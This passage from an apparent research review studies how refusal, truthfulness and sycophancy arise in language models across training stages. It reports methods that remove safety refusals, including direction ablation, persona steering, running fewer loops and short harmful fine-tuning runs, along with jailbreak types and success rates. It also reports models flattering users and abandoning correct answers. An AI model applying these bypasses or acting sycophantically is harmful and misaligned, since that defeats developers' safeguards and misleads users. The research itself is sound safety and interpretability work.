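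The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was the only one whose pretraining data predated ChatGPT. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but often with a short reply that it did not understand or could not help. Ablation did not stop these refusals. In its chat version, Vicuna, ablating Vicuna's own direction stopped refusals, but ablating the base model's direction did not. Du and colleagues later saw the same failure in Llama-3.1-8B, and the Olmo 3 checkpoints also suggest that the direction is mostly new. The claim that base and chat models share a refusal mechanism therefore holds for only some models.

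The base models' training data may explain some of the difference. Commenters on the post pointed out that Qwen 2's pretraining data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and they suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. The prompt also matters. One commenter tested Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public, and it refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format. It refused 100% when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many of those refusals were clumsy.

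### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The direction found by the usual subtraction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture, because the harmful requests are mostly the ones that the model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

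They compared activations at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, the mistakes clustered by content, so a harmful request that the model answered was still close to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction, the mistakes clustered by behaviour, so the same request was close to harmless requests that the model answered. In Llama 2, the directions from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

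Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so researchers cannot distinguish the two by checking whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it.

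The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment, because a direction that only triggered refusal would not produce "Certainly". The second is weaker, because "No" is itself a refusal word. When the request was about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". In an online discussion, a reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words of refusal.

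They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of harm than refusal directions do. That would fit a network with several harm detectors that feed one output.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) similarly separates recognising harm from executing a refusal. Adding its execution direction on harmless prompts raised the refusal rate from 0% to 96% in Llama 3.1, so a model can refuse when nothing harmful is present. But in the same test, the refusal rate reached only 42% in Mistral-7B and 18% in Qwen 2.5. If a single mechanism triggers refusal in those two models, this direction approximates it poorly.

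Jailbreaks can suppress a model's harm signal, its refusal signal, or both. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the directions for harm and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B were close together in the middle layers and far apart in late ones. A jailbreak that asks the model to play an unrestricted character suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. One that rewords the request did the reverse, and one that disguises it as code suppressed both. Signs of harm then reappeared in the activations as the model wrote its answer, though more weakly for the code attack. Chua and colleagues also trained models to link the two signals, which a later section covers.

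A model may also need to decline a question because it has no possible answer, not because it is harmful. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) computed a direction for recognising such questions. Across 11 models, its average cosine similarity with the safety-refusal direction was 0.087. Safety training that strengthens the link between recognising harm and refusing may therefore do little to make a model decline unanswerable questions.

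### Harm is readable before refusal settles

An ordinary model has separate weights for each layer. A looped model reuses the same layers several times, and whoever runs it can choose the number of loops. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses looped models to study how refusal develops while a model processes a request. Its main models, from the Ouro family, normally run four loops.

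After one loop, a linear probe could already identify harmful prompts in Ouro-1.4B with an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.982 after four loops. (AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.) The refusal direction took longer to settle. After one loop, its cosine similarity to the final direction was 0.41 in this model, and 0.49 and 0.84 in two versions with extra reasoning training.

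Running fewer loops therefore weakened refusal while harm was still readable. These are the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, one of the reasoning versions:

| Loops | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 70.5% | 6.2% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 7.2% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 77.5% |

At two loops the model kept 89% of its maths accuracy, but the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. The refusal figures for one loop are less reliable because excluding incoherent answers left only 98 of the 260 harmful prompts.

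Azizi and colleagues also ablated the refusal direction at full depth, which lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B. In the two reasoning versions, refusal fell only from 98% to 75% and from 95% to 89%, so most of their refusals did not depend on that direction. Adding the direction after one loop raised Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's refusal of harmful prompts from 32% to 91% and of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. In the other two models, it raised both by similar amounts, which restored refusal without making it more selective.

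The late settling comes partly from how developers train these models. Standard safety training corrects only the last loop's output, so the refusal direction does not have to exist any earlier. Azizi and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B on the same safety data but corrected its output at a randomly chosen loop for each example. When they ran the model for one loop, it refused harmful prompts 40 percentage points more often than harmless ones, compared with 12 points after standard training.

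Ordinary models seem to behave differently when they lose computation. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts but only 63% of its maths ability. One loop of an Ouro model is also a complete pass through its layers, so if a prompt's harmfulness is readable "after one loop", that may not be especially early by an ordinary model's standards.

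### A persona that can block refusal

Even a fully formed refusal signal may not produce a refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) tested whether a persona (the character a model plays) can interfere with that signal. They computed a direction for a compliant persona from contrasting instructions about how the model should behave, then added it at one late layer while the model processed 313 harmful prompts.

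Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. The model complied with 42.2% of the prompts and gave incoherent or only partly harmful text for 56.2%, so most of the lost refusals did not become useful harmful answers. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

Zhong and Li argue that the persona blocks refusal after the network has already computed it. In Llama, strengthening the refusal direction at an earlier layer did not help (2.6% refusal), but strengthening it after the persona layer raised refusal to 42.8%. The early test is hard to interpret because one automatic judge rated 98.1% of its replies unsafe, while another scored them as almost entirely harmless.

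Their main evidence is that removing the persona direction restored refusal to 96.8%, while removing a random direction did not. But the researchers got the 96.8% by removing the direction at the same layer where they had just added it, which undoes the change. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and refusal then recovered to 85.9%. When they removed it four layers later, refusal recovered to only 49.8%, perhaps because the persona had by then affected other activations.

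The experiment shows that a persona direction can override refusal in these two models, but not that ordinary refusals depend on the assistant persona. The compliant direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with a separately computed direction for the default assistant, and the refusal direction's similarity was about as small, with the opposite sign. To test for dependence, researchers could weaken the assistant direction alone and count refusals. The effect of the assistant description on Pythia suggests that the assistant character matters, but that result comes from changing a base model's prompt.

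### Moving weights between models

Steering changes activations, which disappear after each reply. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for where refusal is stored. For each of two pairs of matching models, they copied weights from the model with safety training into the one without it.

In the first pair, RealSafe-R1-7B had been trained on about 15,000 safety examples and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had not. The second model had already been post-trained as a reasoning model, although the paper calls it a base model. The comparison therefore shows where one round of safety training had its effects, but gives little evidence about what pretraining contributed.

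The largest test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying different weights produced these results:

| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 |
| All MLP weights | 61 |
| Everything in the first half of the layers | 24 |
| Everything in the second half of the layers | 44 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 only | 13 |

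The MLP weights accounted for more of the refusal behaviour than the attention weights, though models like these also have several times as many of them. In the hybrid that refused 61 prompts, all the attention weights came from the model without safety training. So for those prompts, that model's attention already provided enough information about the request for the safety-trained MLP weights to trigger a refusal.

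The same transplant also made the hybrid refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while no hybrid made by transplanting attention weights or groups of layers refused more than 7. The safety-trained model had wrongly refused all 100 prompts, so 33% is not the hybrid's general rate of over-refusal.

Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is concentrated around layers 8 to 11, because that four-layer block was the best one to copy first in all six combinations of model pair and test set. Their results support a weaker claim. On the 100-prompt test, the block restored 13 refusals and the next best block restored 11. In the second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, the same block restored at most 2 refusals out of 30. On one test set, no single block restored any refusals, so the block was selected by a tie-break on other safe answers.

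The blocks also interact. Adding them one at a time to the first pair's hybrid raised refusals from 13 to 64 after six blocks, but the seventh lowered them to 61. Refusal in these models seems to need many layers working together, so there may be no single place that stores it.

### How the training method changes the mechanism

Other researchers report far more concentrated mechanisms. According to the review in Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, one team traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, another attributed over 90% of the causal effect to about 5% of neurons, and a third bypassed safety training by changing a single neuron. These findings need not conflict with the transplants, because disrupting a few components can stop a process that also needs many others.

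Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the training method affects this concentration. They used three methods to train three base models to refuse: imitating example answers, imitating answers that include reasoning about whether the request is safe, and preference training with ORPO. They then used activation patching to find which attention heads and MLP blocks most affected refusal. In the table, a positive effect promotes refusal and a negative one suppresses it.

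| Model | Training | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused | Main effects on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 34.3% | 59.6% | One attention head (−0.33) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | One MLP block (+0.90) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference | 1.2% | 34.4% | Spread over MLP blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B | Imitation | 31.0% | 36.0% | Spread evenly |
| Gemma-2-9B | With reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% | Uneven, mostly MLP blocks |
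| Gemma-2-9B | Preference | 0.0% | 31.6% | Spread evenly |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation | 7.4% | 62.4% | MLP blocks |
| Qwen3-8B | With reasoning | 4.3% | 24.0% | One MLP block (−0.36) |
| Qwen3-8B | Preference | 3.8% | 32.0% | MLP blocks (up to +0.48) |

The attack success rates are for StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes several kinds of jailbreak. The harmless prompts resemble unsafe ones.

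The training method clearly matters, but whether it concentrates refusal in a few components depends on the model. Imitation gave one attention head a dominant role in Llama but spread the effects evenly in Gemma. Training with reasoning had the most consistent influence. In all three models, it produced a refusal direction that differed more from those of the other two methods than those two differed from each other, and in Llama and Gemma it shifted the main effects to a few MLP blocks. Spreading refusal over more components did not make it more accurate, since the Gemma versions with evenly spread effects refused about a third of the harmless prompts.

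The comparison with preference training is not quite fair. Preference training needs pairs of better and worse answers, so those models trained on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the others trained on 20,000. Some of the difference in results may come from the data. Patching also covered individual components only in the five layers with the largest effects, so it could easily miss a mechanism made of many small contributions in other layers.

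When Nguyen and colleagues steered the three Llama versions with a strong refusal direction, their accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 28–36% to 4% or less. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed. Refusal and knowledge seem to be more entangled in Llama, but the experiment doesn't show that Llama's knowledge depends on refusal, because it strengthened refusal rather than removing it.

Patching the first layer affected refusal in eight of the nine trained models. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned concepts of harm during pretraining. Other evidence supports that idea, but this result adds little because activations in the first layer still largely reflect the words of the request. Replacing them would affect refusal no matter when the model had learned about harm. Running the same test on the three base models and on checkpoints from their training would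 help show when the mechanism developed.

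## Honesty: what pretraining supplies and what later training adds

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and then insists that it is Sydney. An honest model needs to represent "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false. It also needs some signal of whether it knows an answer, or it will make one up when asked about an obscure village. And it has to say what it represents as true even when the user disagrees. People call all three honesty, but researchers measure them separately, and a model can have one without the others.

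There is strong evidence that models learn to represent truth during pretraining, and fairly strong evidence that they learn to recognise whether they know something. The evidence on whether they also learn to stand by an answer under pressure during pretraining varies between models and tests.

### Telling true from false

Du and colleagues compared base and post-trained models in two main families, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each family included the developer's final instruction-tuned model and a version with supervised fine-tuning only.

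They first located where facts take effect, using activation patching on pairs like the Paris and Seattle statements. They patched one token at one layer at a time and recorded how far each patch moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", which gave them a map of which tokens and layers affected the answer. For Llama, the maps of the base and instruction-tuned models correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. The highest correlation came from the set drawn from the data used to fine-tune the supervised version. Mistral's correlations were just as high. The only clear mismatch (−0.08) came from a fine-tuned Mistral model that tended to answer "TRUE" even to false statements.

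The correlations are less impressive than they look. The statements in most pairs differ only in their subject, so patching any token before the subject changes nothing in any model. Du and colleagues also set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, so even two unrelated models that could do the task might agree quite well.

Patching, or copying activations, from one model into another is a better test. Patching from the base model into the post-trained model almost always changed the answer as expected, but patching in the other direction often failed. Post-trained models can evidently still use the base model's representations of facts, but they have also developed new ones that the base model cannot use.

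The truthfulness direction also carries over. The researchers computed it on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, both as a probe and by adding it to the activations to flip the model's answer. They scored the flip from false to true as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P}$$

where $P$ is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over false statements, and $\tilde{P}$ is the same figure after steering. If steering moves the average from −0.8 to 0.6, the effect is 1.4/1.8, or 0.78. A score of 1 would mean that the model had become certain of the wrong answer. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Llama model:

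| Statements tested | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
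| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked about as well as the post-trained model's own, and the same was true for Mistral. This is good evidence that post-training keeps a representation of truth the model already had. Similarly, the directions for moral content in Olmo 3 formed early in pretraining.

However, the test covers simple statements, and the model only has to label them. A direction that flips the label might partly represent the word "TRUE" that the model is about to produce.

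### The same test on refusal

Refusal directions transferred much less well, and not only in Llama. The table gives the percentage of requests that each post-trained model refused when Du and colleagues ablated or added either its own direction or its base model's.

| Post-trained model | Harmful, unchanged | Harmful, own direction ablated | Harmful, base direction ablated | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
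|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

Qwen looks like an exception, although the paper treats all three models as cases of poor transfer. Ablating the base model's direction removed most of the Qwen chat model's refusals, nearly as many as ablating the chat model's own direction. This agrees with what Kissane and colleagues concluded about Qwen. They reached a similar conclusion about Gemma, but the paper's results don't support it, because the base model's direction has little effect on Gemma's chat model.

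Kissane and colleagues found that refusal signals transfer better from the chat model to the base model than in the other direction, so a base model can respond to a signal that it does not yet produce reliably.

The two post-trained Llama models also seem to share a similar refusal direction that their base model lacked. Meta made the instruction-tuned model, and the Allen Institute for AI made the fine-tuned one, Tülu 3, from the same base with different data. Yet ablating Tülu's refusal direction in Meta's model cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%. Labunets's explanation would predict this similarity, since most developers train their models to open refusals with much the same words.

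Adding the base direction made Tülu refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model. But Tülu still refused 99% of harmful requests when that direction was ablated, and 79% even when its own direction was ablated. A direction can therefore be enough to trigger refusal in a model that has other ways of refusing.

Some of the contrast between truthfulness and refusal may come from the prompts. All the models received the true and false statements in the same plain-text format. The refusal prompts used the official chat format for each post-trained model and an improvised one for each base model. In Llama, the refusal directions also came from different token positions. The base direction fails so completely in Llama that the contrast is probably real, but the size of the contrast is uncertain.

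### Knowing whether it knows

A model that represents facts well may still invent them when it has none to recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal that distinguishes entities a model can recall facts about from those it can't. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

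They then searched the activations using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j d_j + b$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, $a_j$ is how active the feature is (usually zero) and $b$ is a constant. Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones, or the reverse. They then ranked the features by their lowest score across the four entity types and kept the top ones, so a feature active only on known athletes would not qualify.

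The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on made-up film titles. The autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations for pretraining data, so the features did not come from chat training.

The researchers next tested the features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with 100 questions about unknown entities. The model already declined to answer some of them, and adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline almost all. Removing that direction from the weights, so that no layer could write to it, greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to make up facts about a nonexistent player. For comparison, the researchers repeated the additions with ten random features at the same strength.

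The signal also has a use in the base model. When a model recalls a fact, certain attention heads attend to the entity's name and retrieve the attribute. Adding the unknown-entity direction made those heads attend less to the name, even for entities that the model knew. This may be why the signal exists before a model is trained to admit ignorance. The chat model may therefore decline because recall fails, rather than because it responds to the signal directly. In either case, the late behaviour depends on something the base model had already learned.

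This is the clearest case of a late behaviour reusing an early mechanism. Researchers found the feature in the base model, saw what it does in recall, and showed that removing it from the chat model weakens the later behaviour. For refusal of harmful requests, at least one of these findings is usually missing. In the toy model's terms, pretraining supplies a detector for unfamiliar entities in place of the harm detector $h$, and post-training connects that detector to phrases such as "I don't have access to that information". According to Google's report on Gemma 2, the model's fine-tuning data included examples that encourage such responses.

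The causal evidence from steering is limited because it needed additions about twice as large as the activations, far outside what the model normally computes. The removal experiment avoids this problem, so it is stronger evidence. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were in the same direction but weaker. With only three models, it is hard to tell whether reuse weakens with size or becomes harder to isolate.

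A model may also have a signal of its ignorance and not report it. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the answers leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities, and steering with the known-entity direction pushed them only a little further. In another test, on a chat version of Gemma, they excluded the questions that the model declined. A single feature, normally active on phrases like "remains under investigation", still separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, so the network carried some sign of doubt when it answered wrongly.

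### A default of declining

A circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, forms part of the connection between this signal and the reply. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continues with "Pickleball". When a user asks in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies with an apology and a statement that it cannot find a record of such a person.

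In the chat format, features that respond to almost any conversation activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default, while features for well-known people and topics suppress it. A question about Michael Jordan's sport activates the suppressing features, so the model answers "Basketball". The default must come largely from post-training, because the model does not decline when it is just continuing text.

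Interventions support most of this account. Activating the "known answer" features during the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them during the Jordan question sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. But activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, whereas the equivalent change in Gemma 2 2B made that model refuse almost always. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

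The circuit may also explain some hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. His name weakly activated the features for known people, which suppressed the default of declining even though the model lacked the specific answer. When experimenters suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined. Recognising a name is only a rough guide to whether the model has the answer, so a circuit that relies on recognition will sometimes be wrong.

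Post-trained models also tend to be more overconfident than their base models, for reasons that remain unexplained. Du and colleagues tested whether this comes from entropy neurons, which change how confident a model is without changing which token it ranks first. The base and post-trained versions shared 8 to 10 of their top 10 entropy neurons in all five comparisons, so those neurons do not account for the change.

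### Giving way to the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them regardless of the truth. Researchers often blame preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested when the tendency appears, using 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. (A lineage is the path from one base model to one released model.)

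Each trial starts with a short moral scenario, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then states an opposing opinion, questions the answer without giving a view ("Are you sure?"), or makes a neutral remark. Finally, the model gives its verdict again.

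Capitulation is the extra share of verdicts that flip under an opposing opinion:

$$S = \text{flip rate after an opposing opinion} - \text{flip rate after a neutral remark}$$

The subtraction is essential because, at the end of its main pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B abandoned 46% of the planted verdicts after the neutral remark alone.

In the same model, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. Capitulation to bare questions such as "Are you sure?" rose about 2,000 steps later. The model's tendency to follow an opinion in the user's first message barely changed, which suggests that midtraining taught it how to treat a reply to its own earlier answer. After midtraining and long-context training, the base model's capitulation was 0.54. Post-training then lowered it in the Instruct version and raised it in the Think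 version, each by about 0.15 or less.

Capitulation developed differently in other lineages. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its earliest available checkpoint. In Apertus v1 8B, capitulation stayed low through pretraining, even though the data included instruction-style text, and then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 lineages, the median change from base to released model was 0.11, but capitulation rose in some and fell in others. The tendency usually exists before post-training, but it depends on what the developer put into each stage. The checkpoints do not isolate the cause, because the data, the objective and the amount of training change together.

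The measure also covers more than dishonesty, because the planted verdict may be wrong, and a model that abandons a wrong verdict after an objection still counts as capitulating.

### Three kinds of sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each main training stage in three open models, using three existing tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user argues against it. The second, an opinion test, describes a user's background and beliefs and checks whether the model takes the same side on a disputed question. The third, an advice test, checks for replies that validate users emotionally, avoid direct guidance or accept questionable assumptions. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

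| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandons correct answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Shares user's opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Shares user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
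| Shares user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Flatters in advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Flatters in advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| Flatters in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, so the usual explanation fits these models poorly. Yang and colleagues trace the behaviour to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, but the two stages had different effects. The base models already sided with the user on about 72% of disputed questions, compared with about 50% for random choice. Fine-tuning raised flattery in advice by 27 to 35 points in all three models, so most of the flattery above the base level was added late. However, fine-tuning also made all three less likely to abandon correct answers.

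The base models' high scores for abandoning answers are hard to interpret. The test counts every correct answer that a model gives up, whether or not the pressure caused it, and a base model may change its answer because it continues conversations erratically. This is a serious concern because there were many flips after a neutral remark in Huang and Cai's study.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages. As Huang and Cai summarise it, base models rarely gave up their own correct answers when a user merely challenged them, but post-trained models did. This conflicts with the table, perhaps because of the type of pressure as well as unstable answers. Yang and colleagues' test escalates to justifications and citations, which give a model more text to follow. How much of this behaviour is inherited will remain unclear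 until someone tests both kinds of pressure, with a neutral control, on the same base models.

### Which answers a model gives up

Huang and Cai asked how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which of 240 moral accounts will make a released model give way under pressure, because two models can give way equally often but on entirely different questions. A score of 0 means that the checkpoint's reactions to pressure add nothing to a prediction based on its answers without pressure, and a score of 1 means perfect prediction.

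Base models predicted little, with a median score of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.31 across 29 lineages. In Olmo 3, the supervised fine-tuning checkpoints scored 0.89 for the Think version and 0.53 for Instruct, and the preference-training checkpoints scored above 0.9 for both. Models that share a base can end up very different. Hermes-3 and Meta's instruction-tuned model both come from the Llama-3.1 8B base, but on the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a flip from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3 and only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model.

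This is nearly the reverse of what Chang and colleagues found for jailbreaks, where the pretraining run largely determined which prompts a model failed on. But Chang and colleagues gave every model light safety training with little variation, whereas the released models here went through long and very different post-training. When developers skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning alone, the base model predicted much more (0.33 to 0.94). The amount of post-training may therefore explain much of the contrast.

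Some of the pattern may exist in the base model without showing in its answers. When Huang and Cai added a linear readout of the base model's activations, the prediction score rose by 0.07 for the Olmo 3 7B models and by 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32B models. Some of this information was specific to the lineage, but a readout does not show that the released model uses it.

### Honest behaviour under further training

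In these checkpoint studies, the pattern of which answers a model gives up is fairly stable as training continues. In most lineages with a preference stage, later reinforcement learning barely changed it, though in OLMo 2 32B reinforcement learning produced most of the pattern.

The amount of sycophancy is less stable. In the Olmo 3 7B model that Yang and colleagues tested, reinforcement learning raised agreement with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%. The same stage improved the overall safety score of Olmo 3 7B Think. A stage of training can therefore improve a model's safety score while making it more sycophantic, and a test of refusal would miss the increase in sycophancy.

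Olmo 3's safety data have no separate honesty category, so these results measure a side effect of training rather than whether deliberate honesty training survives. Known-entity features allow a more direct test. Researchers could take a chat model that responds "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar entities, fine-tune it on harmless data such as maths problems, and then check its answers and its unknown-entity signal. If the model starts giving made-up facts while the signal still separates known from unknown entities, fine-tuning has damaged the link between the signal and the model's answers, which was learned late in training, but left the signal from pretraining intact.

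## Short fine-tuning runs that remove refusal

Researchers know much more about how further training affects refusal than about how it affects honesty. Since 2023, they have repeatedly taken a finished chat model, trained it a little more and counted its refusals again. A hundred examples are often enough to remove most refusals, and the examples do not have to be harmful.

### The first demonstrations

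In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on small datasets, then gave the models 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of replies rated 5.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | Llama-2-7B-Chat, after |
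|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Each harmful example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, so the last two rows show benign fine-tuning. It weakened refusal less than the harmful examples did. After benign fine-tuning, the models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds of harmful request.

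Mixing 100 refusals into the 100 harmful fine-tuning examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, measured capability as well as refusal. They trained eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful questions with answers, then asked them 200 harmful questions from categories not in the training data. The models answered between 0% and 25.5% of such questions before the training and between 98% and 99.5% after it. No model's average score on six tests of knowledge, maths, reasoning and reading fell by more than one percentage point, although some scores on individual tests moved by six or more.

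The training examples were all in English, yet the altered Llama-2-13B also answered 98.5% of the harmful questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. A hundred English examples could hardly have taught it to write harmful text in French, so it must already have had that ability. The stable test scores are also evidence that the skills those tests cover did not depend on refusal. Truthfulness may be an exception, because TruthfulQA scores fell as Yang and colleagues added more harmful examples.

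### The first few tokens of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed that refusal is easy to remove because safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They tested this by comparing chat models with their base models, one token at a time, along harmful answers written in advance. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the difference at token $k$ is

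$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$, and $\pi$ is a model's probabilities for the next token. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more.

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the chat model differed from the base model much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later. Once such an answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed 42.1% of the answers harmfully, and when given 40 tokens, it completed 57.0% harmfully.

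The chat models also begin their refusals in very similar ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues started base models' replies with openings like these and measured how often the rest of the reply was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
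| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Pretraining data contains many refusals, so base models can continue a refusal once it has started. Safety training can therefore produce refusals just by making a few opening words more likely. The experiment used only harmful requests, so it does not show that base models refuse selectively. If its reply began by saying it could not help, a base model would probably refuse to give a cake recipe too. The opening-phrase experiment on Olmo 3's base model is better evidence of selective refusal because it included harmless prompts.

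The shortcut would explain why the 2023 attacks worked so quickly. A chat model gives a compliant opening very low probability, so training on harmful answers produces the largest errors and gradients at the first few tokens. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. Most of the change in the model's predictions was at the start of the reply.

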